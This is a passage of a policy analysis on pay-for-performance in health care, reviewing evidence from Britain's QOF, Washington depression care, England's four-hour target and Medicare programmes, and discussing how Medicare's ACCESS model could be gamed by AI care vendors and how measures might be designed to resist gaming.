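Doctors also choose most of what they are judged on. They report six quality measures from a list of 271 and can pick the ones on which they do best. Only one of the six has to be an outcome. *Association Between the Physician Quality Score in the Merit-Based Incentive Payment System* (Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues, 2021) compared the quality scores of 38,830 clinicians with results at their hospitals and found no association with the overall rate of complications after surgery. But where heart surgeons had low scores, more patients died after bypass operations. Both studies looked at one point in time, so they show how well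 the scores track quality, but not whether basing payment on the scores changed it.

### Faster improvement in depression

Pay-for-performance went better in Washington State. In 2008 the state began funding collaborative care for depression in community clinics. In collaborative care, a care manager keeps in touch with the patient and tracks symptoms, while a psychiatrist advises the family doctor on patients who aren't improving. Quality varied widely between clinics in the first year, so from January 2009 the programme made 25% of the payment depend on performance.

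*Quality improvement with pay-for-performance incentives in integrated behavioral health care* (Unützer, Chan and colleagues, 2012) compared 1,673 patients from before pay-for-performance began with 6,304 from after. Unützer told Medical Xpress (2012) that the time most patients took to improve fell from over 60 weeks to less than 25. The University of Washington's *Payment innovation cuts depression time in half* (2012) reported that most of the patients were out of work because of a medical or mental health problem, and more than half had trouble keeping stable housing.

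The clinics were also in their second year of a new way of working, and might have improved without the money. In *Value-Based Payment in Implementing Evidence-Based Care*, Bao and colleagues (2017) tried to allow for this by adjusting for how long each clinic had been in the programme, as well as how severe each patient's depression was. They studied 1,806 patients with starting PHQ-9 scores of at least 10 at 35 clinics. At any point in the first 24 weeks, patients who had not yet improved were improving at a 45% higher rate under the new payments. Unützer and colleagues had estimated 73% with fewer adjustments. This lower estimate fits a pattern Ho and colleagues describe, in which weaker study designs tend to find larger benefits.

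Some doubts remain. The payments began at every clinic on the same day, so there were no unpaid clinics to compare with. Clinics also gave the PHQ-9 more often afterwards, which creates more chances to record a good score. The monthly chance of a patient filling one in rose by 15% relative to what it would have been, so this alone could speed up recorded improvement by roughly 15%. That is well short of 45%, but the margin of error runs from 4% to 103%. (Several of the researchers also had financial ties to the health plan that sponsored the programme.)

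The result is more believable because in 2009 the clinics earned nothing for lower PHQ-9 scores. They earned 5% of their payment for taking part and 5% for each of four steps, which included regular follow-up and psychiatric consultation. Care managers therefore had little financial reason to coax better answers out of patients. ACCESS, by contrast, pays for the score itself, as New York's Medicaid programme does in part. *Proceedings from the 13th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* describes a New York supplement of $37.50 a month for patients whose PHQ-9 or GAD-7 score falls significantly, with an alternative requirement for those who aren't improving.

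The steps that Washington chose also seem to matter for recovery. Psychiatric News (2015) reports that patients who had a follow-up within four weeks were more likely to improve, and improved sooner, though this is only an association.

In a randomized trial, Garner and colleagues paid some therapists extra for delivering a proven treatment for teenage drug and alcohol problems as its designers intended. *Association of Alternative Payment and Delivery Models With Outcomes for Mental Health*, a 2020 systematic review, reports that these therapists became more likely to deliver the treatment competently and that their patients were more likely to receive the full course. But their patients did no better than those of therapists without the bonus, according to National Elf Service's *Pay for performance improves treatment implementation not outcomes*. The researchers pointed out that both groups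 had done unusually well, which left less room for a difference.

### The four-hour target

Since 2004, English emergency departments have had to admit, discharge or transfer nearly every patient within four hours of arrival. The target was 98% of patients until the government lowered it to 95% in 2010. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week owed about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating one. Managers could also lose their jobs.

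A nurse recalled that before the four-hour target, people had spent 12 hours on trolleys. The target was still easy to mock. A graph of waiting times has a huge spike just before four hours, and one medical student complained that "patients are referred to by their time".

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the spike to estimate what the deadline did to patients. They had records of 24.7 million visits between 2011 and 2013, but no reliable data from before the target and no hospitals without it. They therefore proceeded in three steps:

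1. They fitted a smooth curve to waiting times well away from the deadline and extended it across the range from 3 hours to 6 hours 40 minutes. The difference between this curve and the actual times showed how many patients the deadline had moved forward. For patients in the affected range, the average wait fell by 21 minutes.
2. They calculated how many deaths to expect among patients who left between three and four hours, given that some of them would otherwise have left later. Patients who stay longer tend to be sicker, so moving them forward should raise the death rate in this group even if the deadline affects nobody's health.
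3. They compared that expected rate with the actual one. Deaths within 30 days were 0.4 percentage points lower than expected, a reduction of 14%, or one death for every 250 patients.

The second step is the weak point because it assumes that staff did not pick healthier patients to hurry. Gruber and colleagues tested this with characteristics that a hospital cannot change, such as age. If staff were selecting patients, the average age would jump just before the deadline by more than the calculation predicts. Neither the average age nor the share of patients who had come by ambulance did so. Two other tests failed, because the hurried patients were slightly more likely to be women and their previous illnesses were about 4% more serious. Hurrying sicker patients would make the target look less beneficial than it was, so this last failure does not undermine the main result.

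A second concern is that something other than speed might have reduced deaths, because hospitals also admitted 12% more of these patients. Hospitals seem to have made most of the extra admissions to end the measured wait, since the patients received little further treatment. But deaths fell most for serious diagnoses, where waits had shortened most. They also fell by similar amounts whether wards were full or had room, although full wards could take far fewer extra patients. So faster treatment probably saved lives.

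The benefit faded to about 3% after a year, and total costs rose by about 5%. Gruber and colleagues estimated the cost at $43,000 per year of life, assuming that the survivors gained only one year. That is reasonable by American standards and slightly above the usual British limit. Their estimate covers only the effect of the deadline, with staff numbers and equipment held constant, so it doesn't show whether the whole policy was worthwhile.

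Evidence from elsewhere is less clear. Australia's four-hour rule reduced crowding, but Open Forum reports that its effect on deaths is unsettled. New Zealand set a less strict target and invested in new emergency facilities. After the target began, fewer patients left the emergency department before their care was finished, and admission rates hardly changed, according to the Health Research Council of New Zealand.

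### Why the results differed

| Scheme | Main thing paid for | Money at stake | Effect on health |
|---|---|---|---|
| QOF | Many steps of care, some readings | 20–25% of practice income at first | Fewer admissions, perhaps; no clear effect on deaths |
| Premier | Recommended steps of hospital care | Small bonuses | No clear effect on deaths |
| MIPS | Measures that doctors choose | Up to 9% of Medicare payments | Unknown; scores barely track outcomes |
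| Washington | Four steps of one treatment | 25% of programme payments | Faster improvement in depression |
| Four-hour target | Time in the emergency department | Fines of about $300 per late patient | 14% fewer deaths within 30 days |

The successful schemes, Washington and the four-hour target, paid for steps that affected patients more directly than most of QOF's indicators did. A doctor can record that someone smokes without changing anything, but a seriously ill person who sees a doctor an hour sooner gets treatment earlier. The size of the payment cannot explain the different results, because QOF and Washington put similar shares of income at stake. Nor can whether a scheme paid for outcomes or processes, because Washington paid for contact with patients and the four-hour target paid for speed, both of which are processes.

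QOF indicators also tended to improve more the lower they were before payment began, and Washington's weakest clinics responded most. Washington helped clinics improve by giving them training, a shared patient register and access to psychiatrists, and it maintained the incentive by raising or replacing targets once most clinics had met them.

How far to trust each result depends partly on who measured it. Practices supplied their own QOF records, and some altered readings or excluded patients to earn more. The strongest findings about health, both good and bad, rely on death records, which the people being paid did not control.

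Some schemes drew effort away from unpaid work, but others did not. In emergency departments, doctors turned from new arrivals to patients close to the deadline, but mainly when the new arrivals were likely to need a long stay. In Washington, care managers gave the unpaid PHQ-9 questionnaires more often because they did so during the follow-up contacts that earned money. Unpaid work seems most likely to be neglected when staff have only a few minutes and must choose between it and paid work.

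### From clinicians to software

Competition for time should be a smaller problem for AI that delivers care, because a chatbot can ask about smoking, sleep and pain without delaying other patients. But patients will answer only so many questions, and the vendor's engineers and nurses have limited hours. If only the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 affect payment, the vendor will find it hard to justify building a feature that helps people return to work.

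Professional norms are harder to replace. Under QOF, doctors' training, licences and long relationships with their patients still gave them reasons to do things that no indicator covered. Ho and colleagues suggest that payment may have weakened this motivation, which would help explain why care got worse when the money stopped. Software has no such motivation for payment to weaken, but it does unpaid work only if its developer builds that in. The clinicians who supervise it still have professional duties, though at ACCESS prices they will see very little of each patient.

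AI vendors will respond to money as clinics did, and probably faster. Washington's clinics changed their habits with a quarter of their payment at stake, and ACCESS withholds half. A practice has to persuade its staff to work differently, while a vendor can change what every patient sees in one update. That speed is an advantage if the paid step helps patients, but it gives a payer that rewards the wrong thing less time to notice.

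Three years after Scotland ended its pay-for-performance payments to doctors, flu vaccination and the use of clot-preventing drugs in heart disease had held up about as well as in England, perhaps because doctors still thought they were worth doing. When a contract stops paying for a follow-up call, though, an AI vendor can remove the call from the schedule the same day.

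## How records and patient lists were changed to meet targets

Much of the evidence on pay-for-performance comes from records kept by the people being paid. A doctor or hospital can change what goes into the record, or which patients count, and so meet a target without improving care. Both have happened, though gaming is often hard to distinguish from honest record-keeping.

### Blood pressures just under the limit

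Britain's Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) paid family doctors' practices for each heart patient whose blood pressure was 150/90 or less. *Blood Pressure Recording Bias During a Period When the Quality and Outcomes Framework Was Introduced* (Carey et al., 2009) found that doctors increasingly recorded values just below 150.

Some doctors may have rounded 151 down. Others may have measured again, which is good practice because many people's first reading is too high. But repeating only the readings that miss the target biases the record downward. Suppose a patient's true pressure is 152, and readings vary around it with a standard deviation of 8. One reading has about a 40% chance of being 150 or less. If the doctor can take up to three and keep the lowest, the chance is about 78%.

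Habit and the prospect of extra work can distort blood pressure records even when no bonus is at stake. *Association of an Automated Blood Pressure Measurement Quality Improvement Program* covers 11 American clinics where nursing assistants had learned to read blood pressure to the nearest even number, so a fifth of readings should have ended in zero, but a third did. Automatic machines nearly eliminated the excess zeros, yet a systolic pressure of 138 was still more common than expected, particularly in the last measurement of a visit. In trials among pregnant women, *Terminal Digit Preference and Threshold Avoidance in Digital Blood Pressure Measurements* found signs that staff avoided recording 140, the level that triggered an intervention.

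In ACCESS, the Medicare experiment, blood pressure cuffs transmit readings directly, which makes rounding difficult. CMS's *Change Log* (2026) also replaces the average that companies were to report with the individual readings used to calculate it. A company could still measure a patient on several days and submit the best reading.

### Exempting patients from the count

QOF let practices exempt patients from a target, partly so that practices would not avoid people who were hard to treat, according to *The equity dimension in evaluations of the quality and outcomes framework*. *Practice size, caseload, deprivation and quality of care* lists permitted reasons, including that the patient refuses treatment or already takes the highest dose they can tolerate. Without exemptions, a doctor might lose money by respecting a patient's wishes, or be tempted to give a dying patient pointless drugs.

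But exemptions also change the result:

achievement = patients who meet the target ÷ (patients with the condition − exempted patients)

For blood pressure in heart disease, payment began when 25% of patients met the target and reached its maximum at 70%. If 63 of a practice's 100 heart patients met the target, it would score 63% and earn about 84% of the available points. If it exempted ten of the patients who missed the target, it would score 63 ÷ 90, or 70%, and earn all the points.

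*Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2008) used the upper limit to test for gaming at 916 Scottish practices. Only practices below the limit could earn more by exempting patients, and this incentive grew in the scheme's second year, when the payment per point rose by 75%. Practices that had been below the limit in the first year exempted 8.55% of patients in the second, compared with an estimated 7.25% without the incentive. On those figures, about 15% of their exemptions were questionable, though the paper's summary gives a lower estimate of 10.9%.

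The practices below the limit may have had more patients with good reasons for exemption, although the researchers adjusted for local deprivation and illness. Exemption rates were also higher where patients had fewer practices to choose from, which is hard to explain on medical grounds.

Even so, most practices did more than the money required. Gravelle and colleagues calculated that practices could have treated 11.8% fewer patients without losing income. In *Exclusion of Patients from Pay-for-Performance Targets by English Physicians*, Doran and colleagues (2008) found a median exemption rate of 5.3% across more than 8,000 practices and little evidence of widespread gaming. The two studies are compatible, because a small minority of improper exemptions would barely affect the median.

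Exempted patients were slightly more likely to be older, poorer and ill with several conditions, and they were more likely to die in the following year, according to *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*. This is expected if doctors were properly exempting people near the end of life. It also means a practice's score is least informative about some of the patients at greatest risk.

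A practice below the upper limit could also raise its score by leaving patients off its list of people with the condition. Practices above the limit had the opposite incentive, because finding more cases increased their income. Gravelle and colleagues found that practices above the limit reported about 3.5% more cases than they would have below it. Some of the extra patients probably benefited from being diagnosed.

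### The readmissions penalty

Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days of discharge. The penalty initially covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. It can now reach 3% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments. Medicare compares the hospital's readmissions with the number it would expect given how ill the patients were, so a hospital can improve its result by recording more illness. A hospital with 210 readmissions when Medicare expects 200 is 5% over. If fuller records raise the expected number to 210, the excess disappears even though just as many patients return.

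Readmissions did fall. Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues (2016), in *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, report these changes between 2007 and 2015:

| | Conditions with a penalty | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Readmitted within 30 days | 21.5% to 17.8% | 15.3% to 13.1% |
| Returned for an observation stay | 2.6% to 4.7% | 2.5% to 4.2% |

Relabelling readmissions as observation stays seems to explain only a small part of the fall in readmissions. A patient under observation may spend the night in a hospital bed but is officially an outpatient, so the stay does not count as a readmission. If hospitals had been relabelling readmissions to avoid the penalty, observation stays should have risen much faster for the penalized conditions than for others. They rose by only 0.4 percentage points more, while readmissions fell by 1.5 points more. Hospitals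 with larger increases in observation stays also did not have larger falls in readmissions.

*Hospital Revisits Within 30 Days After Discharge for Medical Conditions Targeted by the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Wadhera et al., 2019) counted every kind of return, including emergency visits that did not lead to admission. Total returns rose slightly even as readmissions fell. Some patients may have received suitable care without a full admission, but the lower readmission rate did not mean that fewer people needed to come back.

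Changes in coding matter more. Shortly before Medicare's readmission penalties began, a new electronic claims format let hospitals list many more diagnoses for each patient. Patients looked sicker on paper, so risk-adjusted readmission rates fell without hospitals having to game anything. Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases in Readmissions Credited to Medicare's Program to Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*, found that allowing for the new format removed 48% of the apparent decline for penalized conditions. After they also allowed for differences in starting rates, the remaining decline was no larger than in their comparison groups. They concluded that the penalty either did nothing or reduced readmissions everywhere by about half as much as earlier studies had suggested.

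Researchers also disagree about whether the penalty caused deaths by making hospitals reluctant to readmit people who needed it. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues, 2018) examined about 8 million hospital stays. Before Congress announced the penalty, the death rate within 30 days of discharge after heart failure rose by 0.27 percentage points from one period to the next. It rose by 0.49 points after the announcement and 0.52 points after the penalties began. Death rates after pneumonia also increased, but those after heart attacks did not. The increases were concentrated among people who died without being readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning patients away.

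Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) studied the same conditions in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization*. They agreed that deaths after heart failure had risen, but found that the trend began before the penalty and did not change direction when the penalty started. An earlier study by Dharmarajan and colleagues (2017), *Association of Changing Hospital Readmission Rates With Mortality Rates After Hospital Discharge*, found that death rates were no worse at the hospitals whose readmissions fell most, which is where deaths caused by the penalty should have appeared.

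Hospitals were also treating more milder cases without admitting them, so the patients they did admit were sicker on average. That could raise the death rate even if no one received worse care. The hospital comparison makes large-scale harm unlikely but cannot rule out a smaller effect. Medicare applied the penalty to most general hospitals at once, and the hospitals it exempted, mostly small rural ones, differ too much from the rest for a close comparison.

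### Diagnosis codes in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurers that receive a fixed monthly sum from Medicare for each member. Medicare pays more for sicker members to stop plans from avoiding them. It judges sickness largely by the diagnoses in medical records, so an extra diagnosis can raise the payment even if the member receives no extra care. If a plan gets $1,000 a month for an average member and a diagnosis adds 0.2 to a member's risk score, recording that diagnosis brings in an extra $2,400 a year.

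The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimated in its March 2025 report that heavier coding would add about $40 billion to payments to Medicare Advantage plans in 2025, even after CMS's standard cut to offset it. The commission compares plan members with similar people in Original Medicare, where most doctors earn nothing for listing every chronic illness. Insurers argue that their more complete records capture real disease that Original Medicare misses. They may be partly right, but CMS sets the payment for each diagnosis using Original Medicare's records, so if plans record the same patients more fully, Medicare overpays even when every code is accurate.

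Some diagnoses seem to have had little to do with treatment. In 2024, the inspector general of the US health department reported that plans received an estimated $7.5 billion for 2023 from diagnoses that appeared only in health risk assessments and related chart reviews. An assessment is often a single home visit by a nurse from a company the plan has hired. The claims data showed no other visit, test or treatment for those illnesses in the year the plans recorded them. Either the diagnoses were wrong or the patients were not getting care for serious conditions.

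CMS has since phased in a revised formula that removes or reduces payment for many of the diagnoses that plans coded most heavily. The formula took full effect in 2026, so the 2025 estimate may overstate the current problem.

### AI that writes the record

An AI scribe listens to an appointment and writes the clinical note. Doctors mainly want one to save typing, but fuller notes can also support more diagnosis codes and a higher charge for the visit. By 2025, Riverside Health, a hospital system in Virginia, had reported that after it adopted a scribe made by the company Abridge, its billed physician work rose by 11% and the number of diagnoses per visit that affect risk scores rose by 14%.

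Those figures have no comparison group and cannot show whether the extra diagnoses were justified. If a doctor discusses a patient's kidney disease but forgets to write it down, a scribe that adds it is correcting an error. A scribe could also turn a passing mention of an old illness into a billable diagnosis, and the two additions would look the same on a claim. When the actuaries told PwC in 2026 that providers' AI tools were among their main cost drivers, they were describing the combined effect of both kinds of addition.

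Unlike an AI scribe, AI that delivers care also conducts the conversation. If a vendor's income rises with the number of diagnoses, its software can ask every patient with diabetes whether their feet ever feel numb, and enter the code for possible nerve damage each time one says yes. A nurse might ask only when there is time. The question is sensible if someone then examines the patient's feet, but a vendor testing versions of the conversation might keep it because it increases revenue and never build the follow-up.

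### Report cards for heart surgeons

Around 1990, New York began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries. Pennsylvania soon did the same. No payment depended on the results, but they could damage a surgeon's reputation. Both states adjusted for how ill patients were before surgery, so that surgeons who operated on sicker patients would not look incompetent.

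New York's risk-adjusted death rate then fell sharply. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that hospitals had also begun to report far more risk factors. The share of patients reported as having chronic lung disease, for example, rose from 6.9% to 17.4% in about two years. The fuller reporting accounted for an estimated 41% of the fall.

Many doctors also thought that surgeons were avoiding risky patients. Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care* and found that 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill patients, while 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for them. These are opinions, but the surgeons were describing their own behavior.

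In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for the effect in Medicare records from 1987 to 1994. They followed everyone admitted with a heart attack as well as people who had surgery, because a lower death rate after surgery could come from either better surgery or healthier patients. Surgeons' choices about whom to operate on do not affect who has a heart attack. They measured earlier illness by how much hospital care each person had needed in the previous year, and compared the two states with the rest of the country.

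After the report cards began, people who had bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania were healthier, relative to heart attack patients in general, than those who had it before. Surgeons performed more operations overall, but the increase was among healthier people. Sicker patients became more likely to go to hospitals suited to difficult cases, which was a benefit. But on balance, spending rose and outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest patients.

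Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling on Access to Care and Patient Outcomes in the Elderly*. Between 1987 and 1992, deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients, compared with 19% nationally. Older people who had a heart attack became more likely to get a bypass. The share of New York patients who went to other states for the operation fell from 12.5% to 11.3%, though it might have risen if surgeons had been rejecting risky patients.

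The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found more operations, and choosing healthier patients would also lower the death rate among those who had surgery. The figure for travel out of state would not count patients who had no operation. Dranove and colleagues used the better comparison for detecting selection, but they covered only the first few years, and previous hospital use is a crude measure of surgical risk. Report cards may have done more good later, once surgeons trusted the adjustment and weak hospitals had time to improve.

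Some surgeons may have relied on stereotypes when selecting patients. *Racial Profiling* (Werner, Asch and Polsky, 2005) found that the gap in bypass rates between white patients and Black and Hispanic patients widened in New York after the report cards appeared, but not in the comparison states. Surgeons might have used race as a sign of risks they believed the adjustment missed.

### What a patient's chances are worth in ACCESS

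A surgeon judges risk one patient at a time, but an AI vendor can estimate the chance of success for thousands of people at once and act on those estimates without turning anyone away. CMS lets companies in ACCESS advertise directly to people who might be eligible. A company can ask an advertising platform to find people who resemble the patients it has succeeded with, and the platform may learn not to show the ads to people who are poor, isolated or ill with several conditions. This can happen without anyone choosing those criteria, just as the hospital algorithm in Obermeyer's study disadvantaged Black patients without being designed to.

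How much selection pays depends on the company's success rate. Between 25% and 50%, the number of patients cancels out of the payment formula. In the behavioural health track, where Medicare pays at most $144 per first-year patient:

total payment = $144 × patients × (successes ÷ patients) ÷ 50% = $288 × successes

In that range, a patient who fails adds nothing to the company's final payment, so the expected value of enrolling someone is $288 times their chance of success.

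| Company's success rate | Value of a patient with a 20% chance | Value of a patient with a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | $72 | $72 |
| 25% to 50% | $58 | $202 |
| Above 50% | $144 | $144 |

If care costs $120 per patient, a company in the middle row loses $62 on the first patient and makes $82 on the second. A company comfortably above 50% doesn't have this reason to prefer the second patient, but each patient who is likely to fail reduces its margin above 50%. The incentive to select patients is therefore strongest for companies that are struggling to reach full payment or unsure whether they will.

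A company could also use software to select patients after they sign up. It has 60 days to submit a patient's baseline readings, and if it misses the deadline, CMS removes the patient. By then, the company may have two months of data on whether the person opens the app and answers messages. CMS has not specified in its counting rules whether patients removed this way still count in the success rate. If they don't, a company could let the deadline pass for patients it expects to fail. But it would lose their fees, and a pattern of missing baselines would be easy to see.

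### Targets that follow the patient

ACCESS's main targets depend on where each patient starts, which CMS says reduces the incentive to avoid people whose readings are far from normal. This should be a good defence against the crudest kind of selection. Regression to the mean may even make patients with extreme readings more attractive than those who start just above the limit.

But a high reading is only one of the things that can make a patient hard to treat. Of two patients with the same blood pressure, one may also have five other illnesses, an unsteady income or someone at home with dementia, yet the payment is the same for both. CMS justifies the flat amount by arguing that conditions in a track need similar care and that each extra software interaction costs little. That is reasonable for automated messages, but a complicated patient mainly needs more of a clinician's time, which the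 payment barely covers. The only adjustment for a patient's circumstances is an extra $15 in the first year for rural patients in the two cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks, to help with the cost of distributing devices.

Additional diagnoses can make overall success less likely. In the early cardio-kidney-metabolic track, a patient with only high blood pressure has two targets, one for blood pressure and one for weight. A patient who also has abnormal cholesterol and prediabetes has four targets, but the payment is still $360. If each target has an independent 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all of them falls from 64% with two targets to 41% with four.

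This reverses the incentive in Medicare Advantage, where another diagnosis brings in money. In ACCESS, another diagnosis adds a target the company could miss, so a company could benefit from not noticing that a patient has prediabetes. CMS therefore requires every claim to list all the patient's qualifying conditions in the track. The public directory gives companies some reputational reason to record more illness, because CMS will adjust the published outcomes for risk, and companies may look better if their patients' records show more illness.

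Targets may be easiest to meet with patients who are already well. Under CMS's original terms, if another clinician refers a patient to either cardio-kidney-metabolic track, the company can collect the full first-year rate even if all the patient's readings are already at target, as long as they stay there. This rule encourages doctors to refer people whose medication is working, but it also makes a stable patient with a referral more profitable than an unstable patient who doesn't have one.

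### Patients who get too ill to count

Under ACCESS, a company may remove a patient it can't reach after at least three attempts over at least 30 days, but CMS still counts that patient as a failure. QOF was more lenient, because a practice could exempt a patient who had ignored repeated invitations. The stricter rule is clearly better when software can send invitations at almost no cost.

Patients who become ineligible are no longer counted, and the behavioural health exclusion for suicidal ideation is broad. CMS's rules for the cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks limit this exclusion to "active" suicidal thoughts that may make taking part unsafe, but the behavioural health list has no such limit. Many people with depression have passing thoughts of death, so a company may have considerable discretion to decide who is too ill to stay.

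Suppose a woman enrols with a PHQ-9 score of 16. Five months later her score is 22, and she tells the chatbot that she has thought about killing herself. If the company asks to remove her on the grounds that she is no longer clinically eligible, and CMS agrees, her deterioration will not appear in the company's success rate.

This is an inference from the rules, because CMS has not published a case like hers. The worked example in CMS's draft technical guide, *How to Use the API*, is a woman with diabetes who develops kidney failure and needs dialysis. According to the guide, the system rejects removals in the first 90 days and can send later requests for manual review. So the patient above would probably be left out of the rate, but not automatically, and not if she deteriorated in the second month.

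The rule makes sense because a company that had to count her as a failure might keep her in a service that could not look after her, hoping her score would fall. Removing her from the count makes it easier to transfer her to someone who can help, as CMS requires. The company also has to know her condition before it can justify removing her.

Removing deteriorating patients brings a company little direct financial gain. A company with 1,000 patients and 400 successes earns $115,200. If it removes 20 deteriorating patients halfway through the year, its success rate rises from 40% to 40.8%, but its payment for the remaining 980 is still $115,200. If it can keep what Medicare has already paid for the other 20, it gains up to $1,440 and saves the cost of treating them for six more months. A company with a success rate above 50% would lose money by removing them, because it would give up the second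 half of their fees. The larger benefit is a higher success rate, which affects whether CMS expels the company.

The same thing can happen with physical illness. The cardio-kidney-metabolic track accepts people with moderate kidney disease (stages 3a and 3b) but excludes those with kidney disease at stage 4 or beyond, severe heart failure, or an acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks. The care is supposed to prevent these outcomes, among others. CMS requires kidney tests at the start of the year but sets no target for them because the disease progresses too unpredictably. If a patient's kidney disease progresses from stage 3b to stage 4, the company has missed no kidney target, and once it reports the change, the patient can be excluded from the success rate.

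## Designing measures that are harder to game

A payer can limit gaming by tying less money to a measure or by making the measure harder to distort. The right balance depends largely on how easily a vendor can raise the score without improving patients' health.

### How much money should depend on a measure

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why a fixed wage can be better than a bonus, even when the payer has a good, objective measure. In the model, a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. A bonus for a measured task draws time and attention away from the rest. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the smaller the bonus should be, and it can fall to zero if the neglected work matters enough. For example, if teachers earn more when test scores rise, they may spend less time on anything the test leaves out. Similarly,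 if a chatbot's developers are paid for measured results, they may spend less time on the aspects of care that aren't measured.

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied what happens when the measure itself differs from what the payer wants. He showed that such a contract generally can't provide ideal incentives, even if the person being paid doesn't mind risk. A simple version of the model gives the best size for the bonus:

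1. A vendor can put effort into treatment (t) or into raising the score alone (s). A unit of treatment adds one point to health and one to the score. A unit of score-raising adds one point to the score and nothing to health.
2. Treatment costs t²/2 and score-raising costs k × s²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The number k is the cost of score-raising relative to treatment.
3. The payer values a point of health at 1 and pays a bonus of b for each point of score. The vendor keeps going until the next unit would cost more than it earns, which happens at t = b and s = b/k.
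4. The net benefit is the health gained minus the cost of all the effort, or b − b²/2 − b²/2k. This is highest when b = k/(k + 1).

The table gives the net benefit as a percentage of what a perfect measure would achieve.

| Relative cost of score-raising (k) | Best bonus rate | Net benefit at the best rate | Net benefit at a 50% rate | Net benefit at a 100% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 69% | 75% |
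| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| ¼ | 20% | 20% | −25% | −300% |

A 50% bonus is worse than no bonus when gaming the score costs a quarter as much as treating patients, because the vendor wastes more effort on gaming than the extra treatment is worth.

Software makes treatment cheaper too, so k falls only if raising scores gets cheaper faster than treatment does. That seems likely for a mood questionnaire, since a few well-timed messages could shift every patient's answers at once, but unlikely for a laboratory test. A payer should therefore tie less money to PHQ-9 scores than to blood sugar, but ACCESS withholds half the payment in both cases.

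The model's bonus rate is a share of the improvement's value, not of the fee. Suppose a real recovery is worth $1,000 to the patient and Medicare together. An ACCESS company with a success rate between 25% and 50% earns $288 for each additional success in behavioural health, a rate of about 29%. That would be too high if k were a quarter and too low if k were 1. Nobody knows k for a therapy chatbot. The model also leaves out any harm that score-raising does to patients, which would justify a lower rate.

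There is some evidence that companies consider these problems when choosing measures. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examined bonus contracts for managers of car dealerships. Firms appeared to base the main bonus on the measure that did best on risk, distortion and resistance to manipulation. This finding does not show whether the approach worked.

### Who takes the reading, and when

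If a vendor collects the questionnaires, it can choose a fortnight when patients are doing well and influence the conversation before they answer. The obvious remedy is to have someone else collect them on dates the vendor doesn't choose.

The best evidence for independent auditing comes from factories. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit, much as British doctors did with blood pressure. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted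 less.

ACCESS resembles the old system in Gujarat. Companies collect their own scores, and each company employs or contracts with the medical director who must "reasonably validate" them.

Interviewing every patient would be expensive. If a telephone interview cost $40 (an invented figure), 1,000 interviews would cost $40,000, out of the maximum of $144,000 that Medicare pays for 1,000 first-year behavioural health patients. Interviewing a random sample of 100 would cost $4,000, or less than 3% of that maximum. Two PHQ-9 scores from a patient who feels the same typically differ by about 3.5 points, so the average difference across 100 patients would have an error of only 0.35 points (3.5 ÷ √100). That is precise enough to detect a company whose own scores understate symptoms by an average of a point or more. But the sample is too small to set the payment, because a success rate from 100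 patients could easily be off by 10 percentage points.

Interviewers also shouldn't know who received the product. *Observer Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials with Measurement Scale Outcomes* (Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2013) examined trials in which some assessors knew which treatment patients had received and others didn't. Those who knew exaggerated the effect by about 68%. If the same interviewers also called a control group, they wouldn't have to know which group anyone was in.

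An outside interview can't remove all of the software's influence on what patients report. A patient who has learned from a chatbot not to count tiredness as a symptom won't mention it to the interviewer either.

### Using every reading

Averaging several readings removes most of the benefit of waiting for one that happens to be favorable. In the earlier example, the patient's true PHQ-9 score stays at 12, but the baseline reading was 14, so a final score of 9 counts as success.

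| Final score used | Chance of a false success, independent errors | Chance of a false success, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 16% | 16% |
| Best of six | 65% | 45% |
| Average of three | 3% | 8% |

(The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in any two readings.)

The payer has to receive every questionnaire the patient completes, or the vendor can choose which ones go into the average. An average over the whole year would penalize a vendor whose patients recover late, so the scores should come from a fixed period near the end of the year. The added burden is mostly the patient's time, and two extra questionnaires don't take long.

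### Paying for the difference from a control group

Averaging and outside interviews don't remove recovery that would have happened anyway. A randomized control group does, if the payer subtracts its success rate:

payment = fixed fee + bonus × (company's success rate − control group's success rate) × number of patients

If 35% of patients would reach their targets without treatment, a company with 1,000 patients and a useless product would collect $28,800 under the current formula, on top of its guaranteed $72,000. CMS could instead pay the second $72,000 in proportion to how far the company beat its control group, with full payment at 15 percentage points. Each success beyond the control rate would then be worth $480, and a useless product would earn none of the second $72,000, ignoring chance differences between the groups.

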